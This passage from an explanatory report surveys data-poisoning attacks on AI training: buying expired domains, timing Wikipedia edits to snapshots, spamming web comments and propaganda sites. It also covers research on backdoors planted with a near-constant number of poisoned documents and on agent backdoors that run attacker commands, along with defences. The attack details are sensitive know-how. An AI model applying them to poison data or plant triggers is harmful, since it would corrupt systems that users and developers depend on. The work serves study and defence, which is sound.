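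In 2022 the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets, checked which expired ones were for sale, and ranked them by images per dollar. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The paper's text says that $1,000 would have bought between 0.02% and 0.79% of each dataset. Its table, which uses 2023 prices, gives slightly lower minimum shares, some of which appear here:

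| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

A given share of an older dataset is usually cheaper because more of its domains have had time to expire. New datasets are vulnerable too, because domains can expire during compilation. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and $1,000 would have bought 0.1% of its images on the day of its release. The older datasets are also much smaller. The same $1,000 would have bought about 600 images in FaceScrub and 230,000 in the newer LAION-2B-en, so an attacker who needs a certain number of images, rather than a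 certain share, would do better with LAION-2B-en.

The attacker can't change the captions, because the dataset's compilers copied them from the original web pages and stored them in the list. The captions matter because developers use these datasets to train models that match pictures with text. The attacker can instead choose images whose captions already contain the right word. To make a model label a certain photo "apple", they would look for 1,000 images with "apple" in the caption on cheap expired domains and replace all of them with that photo.

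The researchers tried this on their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The model gave six of ten photos the label the attacker wanted. In a second test, they made an image generator's safety filter classify nine of ten harmless photos as unsafe. Each photo required replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. However, the researchers had picked labels that appeared in at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains, so an attacker who needed a rare word might not find enough images on domains for sale.

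The attack also affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To estimate how many, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if the visitor requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on the purchased domains and little else. By that measure, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months.

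The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. In CC3M, only one domain had both changed owners and begun returning different pictures, and its new owner was showing advertisements. The evidence for LAION-400M is weaker. More than four million domains hosted at least one altered image, mostly because of changes such as resizing, and the researchers checked only a few thousand of those domains.

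### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia's articles, so an attacker can poison them without owning the domain. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to end up in a training set. But Wikipedia bars crawlers from copying the live site and offers regular snapshots instead. A snapshot keeps any malicious edit present when the article is copied, even if a volunteer reverts it a minute later.

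Let t be the time at which the snapshot program reads an article, e the time of the malicious edit, and Δ the time it takes volunteers to undo that edit. The edit gets into the snapshot if

t - Δ ≤ e ≤ t

For example, if the program reads the article at 14:00 and volunteers take 40 minutes to revert a malicious edit, the attacker has to make the edit between 13:20 and 14:00.

In 2022 an attacker could predict fairly well when the program that takes snapshots of Wikipedia would reach a given article. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published the starting time. Several copies of the program ran in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order of ID number, at nearly the same speed every time. If the program had reached an article five hours into the previous snapshot, it would probably do so about five hours into the next one.

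The snapshots don't record when the program read each article, but Carlini and colleagues inferred these times from the public list of edits. If a snapshot includes a 13:50 edit to one article but lacks a 14:10 edit to a later one, the program must have read any article between them after 13:50 and before 14:10. Combining many such bounds gave the time to within 27 minutes on average, and most predictions for the next snapshot were accurate to within another 30 minutes or so. About 32% of corrections took more than an hour, so a malicious edit still had a fair chance of entering the snapshot even if the prediction was off by that much.

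The researchers estimated that an attacker who made one edit per article could get 6.5% of those edits into a snapshot of English Wikipedia. This is lower than 32% because they counted an edit as too late if the program taking the snapshot might already have passed the article, and they gave volunteers the longest possible time to undo it. For ethical reasons, they never edited Wikipedia themselves. But the estimate ignores bans on vandals and limits on how fast one person can edit, so nobody could really poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia. The figure is more useful as the average chance that a single edit gets into the snapshot.

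The same method gave rates between 0.95% and 25.3% for Wikipedias in other languages, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so the timing of their snapshots is easier to predict. Models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because less other text is available.

### File hashes, random order and delay

Dataset compilers can stop split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code calculated from the file. The user's software recalculates the code after downloading and discards any image that doesn't match. The maintainers of CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B adopted hashes after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

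But hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded the rest. Requiring a matching hash therefore discards about two thirds of the dataset. LAION-400M made the check optional, and Carlini and colleagues say many people prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design an image to match it.

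Publishing hashes helps only if downloaders check them. PubFig and FaceScrub had included hashes for years, but when the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one script per dataset checked them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. One criticism in peer review was that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them.

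For snapshots, they suggested two defences. Wikimedia could read the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep an edit in place all day to be sure of getting it into the snapshot. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so an edit made at a random moment would have about a 90% chance of missing the snapshot. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Volunteers make about half of their corrections within five minutes and 90% within a day, so this would cut the remaining vandalism to a fifth. Neither defence would stop a false statement plausible enough for volunteers to leave in place.

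Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out, but its changes since then address other problems. In January 2026 it stopped producing mid-month snapshots and began publishing a new set of text exports beside the old ones, according to the task-tracker record *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026). The record mentions neither random order nor a review delay. Wikimedia's download page now discourages use of the old text files, although the old system still exports current articles.

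Monthly snapshots give an attacker fewer opportunities than twice-monthly ones. If each attempt on an article had an independent 6.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year would fall from 80% with 24 snapshots to 55% with 12. The 6.5% figure comes from the 2022 system and may be wrong for the new exports. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) records that the new files also come with hashes. These let a user confirm that a download matches what Wikimedia published, but they would not reveal a false edit that was in an article when the export program read it.

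### Posting comments on ordinary web pages

Both attacks require the attacker to know in advance which pages will supply the training data. Most training text for language models comes from broader collections such as Common Crawl, the public web archive. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set, while Wikipedia supplies only 0.067%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who doesn't know which pages a developer will use and posts automated comments on as many websites as possible.

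They estimated the chance that a comment would reach a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

P(page has comments) × P(comment captured) × P(page survives filtering)

**Comments on the page.** Among 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release, 3.4% had visible comments.

Developers use software to extract a page's main text and drop menus and other clutter. When researchers replaced real comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of web pages, 71.9% of the poisoned comments survived extraction.

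Developers then filter out pages that look like junk. In the Dolma 3 process, 28.8% of the pages passed simple rules on things such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a test for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier, leaving 5.5% of the original pages.

The product is about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues set the attacker's target at 250 poisoned documents, which had been enough to plant a backdoor in earlier experiments. At 0.13%, the attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages but would post only about 6,300 times, because most of those pages have no comments.

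This may be too optimistic for the attacker. The researchers didn't post on live websites, and a stored page doesn't show whether the site blocks bots or deletes spam. In a wider count of pages with comment software, only 23% had a form that worked without an account. If the same share applied here, an attacker unwilling to create accounts would have to search more than 800,000 pages to find enough open forms. The sampled pages were also all in Common Crawl already, while a real attacker has to guess which pages the crawler will visit next.

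According to the paper, 0.13% of Common Crawl would be more text than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. To poison that much, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows it, which means posting about 68 million comments for a single release of roughly two billion pages. An attack that needs 250 poisoned documents is a much more realistic threat.

The researchers had a language model revise its poisoned comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived the filters, but the survival rate didn't rise significantly. The filters judge whole pages, so a comment of about 40 words probably has little effect on whether a page passes. They kept 7.2% of real comments, only slightly more than the share of poisoned ones they kept. An attacker could gain more by choosing pages that are likely to pass, which is easier when developers publish their filters, as Dolma 3's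 developers did.

### Why advertisements don't work

An attacker can easily put text on thousands of other people's pages by paying an advertising network, but Common Crawl is unlikely to save that text. The website sends a page with an empty slot and a short program that fetches an advertisement after the page opens in a browser. Common Crawl saves the page without running such programs. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in its files and found no text advertisements.

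Some crawlers do run the programs, so the researchers opened 10,000 pages with the programs running. Three quarters of the slots then contained an advertisement in a separate frame, which the browser keeps apart from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text on the page itself, but it came from Google's automatic suggestions or stray code rather than from an advertiser.

### What rewriting removes

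Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages one paragraph at a time to see which kinds of poison survive rewriting.

| Poison | Share surviving |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger phrase for a jailbreak | 6.7% |
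| Claim that one company is better than its rival | 65.3% |

Rewriting therefore works well against backdoors that need an exact trigger, but lets through most false claims written in ordinary English. In the jailbreak test, it removed most of the triggers, but the harmful answers still survived 70% of the time. An attacker whose text will be rewritten would do better to spread a false claim than to plant a backdoor.

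Planting a claim may take far more than 250 comments, however. The researchers trained models on text that favoured Boeing over Airbus, for instance, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured name. With 0.001% of the training text poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) chose it 63.7% of the time, up from 52.5% without poison. That model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the poison came to about 520,000 tokens, or 10,000 comments of the length used in the study. At the survival rates above, the attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments.

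Much of the effect disappeared when the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, as developers do before releasing a chatbot. The preference fell to 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. Smaller models kept more of the effect. These results suggest that swaying a finished chatbot's opinions through comments is hard, though the models were tiny by current standards and the researchers tested only three pairs of companies.

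Developers could remove comments before training or filter them separately from the rest of the page, though this would lose some useful discussion. They could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post. Website owners can require accounts and limit how often people comment, and spam already gives many of them a reason to do so.

### Propaganda sites and chatbots

The best-known suspected attempt to seed training data is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that mostly copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers filter the network's sites out of their data. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that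 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the sites seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers.

A chatbot can pick up a false claim from its training data or from a web search it runs while answering. The two sources are easy to confuse because the user sees the same wrong answer either way. If the claim came from a search, the developer can quickly block the website, but removing a claim learned in training may require training the model again.

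The early evidence came from chatbots' answers and can't separate the two. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions about Kremlin narratives to four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The two audits asked different questions, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the chatbots had improved.

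Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to gaps in the available information, not to manipulation. If few reliable websites cover a topic, a search may return propaganda. But someone can also exploit such gaps on purpose, and Maristany de las Casas (2025) says in *Talking points* that hostile states may be targeting them. According to Lawfare, false stories can also spread through so many other websites that they reach search results without anyone aiming them at a chatbot. Blocking the original site won't remove those copies.

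*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the DFRLab research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, looked at training data directly. By November 2025, Common Crawl held about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site, up from 37 a year earlier. That is still a tiny part of the archive, and developers may filter the pages out before training. The researchers couldn't test whether a model had learned from these pages because they used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model whose training data ended in December 2023, before most of the pages existed.

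Tests on older material gave mixed results. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of an article and checked whether it could continue the text:

- It reproduced most of a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times that year.
- It couldn't reproduce articles from a website run by Doppelgänger, a covert Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.
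- It couldn't reproduce articles from Glassbridge, a network of sites linked to Chinese public-relations firms. The sites used a program to load their articles after the page opened, so Common Crawl had saved empty pages, just as it does with advertisements. Press releases that the sites had published as plain text did get through.

DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The RT result shows that a model memorised a propaganda article, but RT is a large, openly state-run outlet, and nothing suggests it wrote the article for language models. A model that can continue an article from its first sentence also won't necessarily present the article's claim as true when asked about it. The covert campaign had the least success in these tests, despite thousands of archived pages.

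### Activists and a hot-dog champion

Some people now try to poison AI systems as a protest. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI companies' crawlers. A source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. By August the movement was growing, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that a Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers, and that its members had once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that President Trump had died of rabies.

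The DuckDuckGo error came from a search summary, so it is weak evidence that anyone had altered a model. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a stunt that is also weak evidence. A journalist spent 20 minutes writing a page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. Despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search, because developers don't collect a page, train a new model on it and release the model within a day.

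Live search is a much easier target than training data. The journalist needed one page on a subject that nobody else had written about, and he could check the result the next day. Poison Fountain's members would have to wait for a company to collect their code, fail to filter it out and release a model trained on it. Even then, they would find it hard to tell whether their code had caused a programming mistake or the model would have made it anyway. Nobody has reported how many websites have joined the project.

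## How many poisoned documents a language model needs to see

Graf and colleagues took their target of 250 poisoned documents from an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues found that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, however large the model and its training set. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%.

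### 250 documents at every size

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found efficient, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times.

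The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger, and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured the perplexity of each model's output, or how unpredictable the text was, on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The researchers didn't test any number in between, so the threshold could be well below 250.

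| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

Because the number of poisoned documents required is fixed, an attacker does the same work to poison the largest model as the smallest. If poisoning required a fixed share of the training data instead, the largest model would take 22 times as many documents, and large models would be safer for that reason alone. A bigger crawl also gives an attacker more pages to post on, and the developer has to find the same 250 documents in much more data.

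The result has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and it does little for an attacker beyond making the model useless when the trigger appears. The largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none of the 72 models went through the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

The documents were also long, at 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The comments in Graf and colleagues' study averaged about 52 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only 13,000. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker who posts comments may need far more than 250 of them.

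### Why clean text dilutes the poison so little

Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the extra clean text they train on. But the smaller models gave similar results when trained on half or double the usual amount of text, so model size can't be the whole explanation.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an openly released chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public interface to switch from English to German after a trigger. This backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, across the same range of dataset sizes.

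They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, where n is the total number of training examples and m is the number poisoned:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^m)

As m grows, 0.9^m shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. To keep the same success rate, m has to grow only in proportion to log log n, which increases extremely slowly. By this formula, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 requires about five more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data could produce a different formula, so this one is a summary of their results, not a general law.

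Clean text dilutes the poison only weakly, probably because most of it doesn't contain the trigger. A million web pages that never include a certain odd phrase give the model no evidence about what should follow it.

Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, found a case where clean data did overwhelm the poison. They trained models to continue DNA sequences and tried to make a fixed sequence follow each of three triggers. One model read DNA in blocks of six letters, and one trigger ended in a block that appeared about 31 million times in its training data. About 27,000 poisoned examples trained the model to produce the attacker's sequence after that block, but the clean examples trained it to produce something else, and the backdoor never worked. A nearly identical trigger worked in a model that read one letter at a time, and triggers with rarer endings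 worked in both models. The amount of clean data therefore seems to matter less than how often it contradicts the attacker's rule.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, look for a mathematical explanation in a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. Let π be the poisoned share of the data and α the strength of the trigger, meaning how far it moves an input. The strength needed for a given success rate is

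α ∝ π^(-1/2) if the model's features are fixed in advance

α ∝ π^(-1/4) if the model can adapt a feature to the data

If the poisoned share of the training data falls by a factor of 100, a model with fixed features needs a trigger ten times as strong, while one that learns its features needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. Networks trained on small image datasets also needed weaker triggers when they could learn features. This helps explain why older estimates based on linear models made poisoning look harder than it is. But the result doesn't predict that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough at any dataset size, because the attacker would still need a somewhat stronger trigger as the dataset grew. It is also unclear what trigger strength would mean when the trigger is a phrase.

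### Early, late or spread out

In their main experiments, Souly and colleagues scattered the poisoned documents at random through the training data, which is also the arrangement an outsider posting on the web should expect. To study other arrangements, they resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers had published copies from throughout its training. Souly and colleagues taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger.

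In one test, researchers trained the model on batches made entirely of poisoned documents, starting after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches. Each time, the backdoor worked well after four poisoned batches, so the amount of clean text the model had already seen made little difference.

Four batches contained 4,096 poisoned documents, however, and packing them together was inefficient. The training program updates the model once per batch, and Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of updates to learn the behaviour. A hundred poisoned documents in one batch contribute to one update, while the same hundred in separate batches contribute to a hundred. An outsider's documents are normally scattered across batches, so the attacker gets the more efficient arrangement without any extra work.

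Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Among backdoors that were almost perfect at first, some faded faster than others depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but the researchers had too few cases to say why. Clean training also quickly stopped the model from reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Poison introduced early in training may therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker but also harder to find by accident.

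The order mattered more in fine-tuning. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Learning rate that falls to near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Most effective | About as effective |
| First | 20 examples can work, but later clean training wears the backdoor down | Mostly ineffective |
| Last | 100 examples work, 20 do not | Largely ineffective |

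(The learning rate sets how much each update changes the model.)

Poisoned examples placed at the end of training fail under a falling learning rate because the final updates are too small to teach the model much. The failure of 20 examples at the end under a constant rate is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that the preceding clean training somehow made the behaviour harder to learn. An attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 than in one of 10,000, which supports this explanation.

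The appendix with these results is not entirely consistent. According to its text, 20 poisoned examples at the start are enough, but according to a figure caption, poison at the start is "mostly ineffective". Both could be true if the backdoor survives only when little clean training follows. The success rate fell almost to zero after about 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples came first. The amount of clean data can therefore determine whether the attack works when all the clean data follows the poison, even though it is unimportant when the poison is mixed in evenly.

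In models that generate proteins, the number of poisoned examples needed also depended on when they appeared during training. Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval*, trained two such models, each with about 300 million parameters. When 1% of the data was poisoned throughout, the backdoor began to work most of the time after about 5,000 to 12,500 poisoned examples. When poisoned examples were very rare at first and gradually became more common, it took only 200 to 1,000.

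The gradual schedule is weighted towards the end of training, but the backdoor appeared long before then. By the published schedule, the model had seen 200 poisoned examples after 13% of its training and 1,000 after 29%. With constant poisoning, it had seen 5,000 after 4%. The model in the gradual runs had therefore learned more about proteins before it saw most of the poison, and the poison was spread over more updates. Either difference could explain why the gradual runs needed fewer poisoned examples, and the experiment can't separate them. The authors warn against treating any of their numbers as universal thresholds.

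### Training that removes a backdoor

Developers can weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger if their later training covers the behaviour it causes. Souly and colleagues tested this on their language-switching models by fine-tuning them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a longer run cut it almost to zero in Pythia. The test favours the defender because it assumes they know the problem involves German, which in practice they would have to guess.

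Ordinary safety training can also disable a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted one during fine-tuning, then deactivated it by training the model on clean preferences, which are pairs of answers marked better and worse. In earlier work that Souly and colleagues review, backdoors that produced gibberish survived safety training, while most of those that unlocked harmful answers did not. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but developers have no particular reason to include examples about gibberish.

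### A backdoor that runs commands

An AI agent with access to a computer can do more damage than a chatbot. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make such an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time, so one planted command would allow many different attacks.

The attacker in this study can only add text to the pretraining data. The attacker doesn't know the model's design, the rest of the data, the later training, or the format of the requests the finished agent will receive. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent in three stages: training on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on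 tasks with checkable results.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. One imitated a conversation in which an assistant sees the trigger and replies with the command. The other stated the rule in ordinary prose as though it were established practice, for example in a note about a software fix. With the more effective of two triggers, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 92.7% of the time using the prose documents, against 3.2% using the imitation conversations. They suggest that the model learns a way of responding from the conversations, which later training can overwrite, but learns a supposed fact from the prose, which later training never corrects. The prose is also harder to filter out because it has no unusual format.

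That trigger was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic". The other trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks that doesn't occur in normal text. The table shows how often the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on the same prompt, when the poisoned documents were written in prose. The ranges cover three training runs.

| Model size | Ordinary string | Rare string |
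|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5% to 30.6%) | 2.1% (0% to 3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4% to 83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3% to 9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9% to 96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8% to 20.0%) |

All three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text and poison, and the larger models were more vulnerable on average. Results for the smaller models varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed.

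On a single try, the largest model produced the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary string and 1.8% of the time with the rare one. With 32 tries, the rare string succeeded on 10.5% of prompts. If every try had an independent 1.8% chance of success, that figure would have been about 44%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts.

The later training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. With the ordinary string, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate had been lower before these stages, probably because the model hadn't yet learned to act as an agent. The preferences came from the same collection of safety data that deactivated the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. That backdoor unlocked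 harmful answers, which the data covers directly, while this one made the model run a command in response to an innocent request.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the poisoning, because the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones and never produced the command on a standard set of 300 command-line tasks.

As with prompt injection, the harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) found no public record, as of 5 August 2026, of an attack that went all the way from a dormant implant to coordinated destruction.

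### Who supplies the trigger

Like most backdoors, one triggered by the rare string requires the attacker to have access again after training. The attacker has to place the string on a web page or in a message that the agent will read. Indirect prompt injection requires the same access, so an attacker who has it could try an injection without poisoning anything.

When the trigger is an ordinary file path, victims set off the backdoor themselves by asking the agent to work with a matching path, so the attacker needs no access after training. The backdoor worked almost as often on paths that weren't in the poisoned documents, so the attacker doesn't have to guess exact file names.

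In exchange, the attacker gives up control over where and when the backdoor activates. An attacker can show a rare string to one chosen victim at a chosen moment, but an ordinary string may activate the backdoor on many machines, including that of someone who notices and reports it. The ordinary string also has to be common on the victims' computers but rare in clean training text, or the backdoor may fail as the DNA trigger did.

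The difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may come partly from the tasks as well as the triggers. The prompts with the ordinary string asked the agent to set something up, and downloading a script is a natural step in that. The prompts with the rare string asked for unrelated jobs, such as checking files, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. The reported controls also include no set-up requests with a different company's name in the path. The poisoned agent might run the command on some of those too, which would make the backdoor less selective than it appears.

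### Whether harder behaviours need more poison

Hu and colleagues' main experiments used far more poison than Souly and colleagues' did. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens, so a 0.1% share of 100 billion tokens came to 100 million tokens in roughly 500,000 documents. They also tried smaller amounts:

| Backdoor | Documents | Tokens | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Worked |
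| Command, 4 billion, ordinary string | About 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% |
| Command, 4 billion, rare string | About 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| Command, 4 billion, rare string | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Command, 4 billion, rare string | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| Command, 4 billion, ordinary string | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0% |

(The percentages in the last column are success rates within 32 tries, after all the later training.)

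The paper emphasises that the backdoor survived with only 2,500 documents, but this result comes from one training run. In that run, the command appeared on about 14 in 1,000 prompts with the trigger and never on the same tasks without it. An appendix reports that runs with 250 documents failed at every model size.

Those failures don't contradict the result for gibberish, because 250 of the shorter documents contain only about an eighth as many tokens as the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. The run with 2,500 documents is a closer match, with slightly more poisoned text than theirs. Its backdoor rarely worked, which could be because the command was a more complicated behaviour than gibberish or because the model went through three more stages of training before the test.

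Hu and colleagues' results don't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for this behaviour. With 50,000 poisoned documents containing the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. If the number needed were constant, these rates might have been similar even though each model trained on a different amount of text. But these were single runs, and even at the full 0.1% poisoning rate, success rates for the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. For the more dangerous ordinary string, the researchers tested no counts between 250 and about 500,000 documents on the largest model.

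Fine-tuning offers better evidence because each run takes little compute, so researchers can do many. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to make an agent take a hidden action, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when poison made up almost half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The count therefore mattered more than the share here too, but the attack needed at least eight times the 50 to 90 examples that the language switch needed in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181, so this is a weaker test of whether the required count stays constant than Souly and colleagues' hundredfold range.

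The share of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor was hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 working backdoors activated on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When they did, only 7 of 27 were that selective. An outsider will never get close to that proportion in a web-scale dataset, but someone who supplies data for a small fine-tuning job could.

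Chance also matters when the number of poisoned documents is near the threshold. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training loss was almost identical. An attacker who barely reaches the threshold can't count on success, and a developer can't tell from the loss whether the attack worked.

Other fine-tuning experiments needed far fewer poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra parameters that people train instead of changing the whole model. Its backdoor became reliable at 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and at 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. Pallakonda and colleagues also trained adapters, so the use of adapters alone doesn't explain why they needed 750 or more. The number seems to depend heavily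 on the behaviour, the data and the training settings. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed for the language switch from 90 to 20.

The biological models provide limited evidence on this question. In the DNA models, no backdoor worked until about 0.35% of the data seen so far was poisoned, and the successful ones were close to their maximum effect by about 1%. But each model trained on a single amount of data, so the results don't show whether a backdoor requires a certain share of poisoned data or a certain number of poisoned examples. The poison also became more common as training went on, which the authors say probably helped the attacker.

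To find out whether a command-running backdoor needs a constant number of poisoned documents, researchers would have to repeat Souly and colleagues' design with Hu and colleagues' agents, using several dataset sizes, document counts and seeds. Pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took Hu and colleagues 4.5 days on 16 Nvidia H200 chips. Testing three dataset sizes, four document counts and three seeds would require 36 pretraining runs. If those runs also averaged 4.5 days, they would take about 2,600 chip-days, not including the training needed to make the models act as agents.

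## Altering the model itself in federated learning and model sharing

An attacker with model control can change the model's parameters directly, whereas one who poisons training data can't be sure what the model will learn, because somebody else does the training. Outsiders get model control in federated learning, where many devices train one model together, and in model sharing, where people download a finished model, alter it and publish the result.

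### How one device can replace the average

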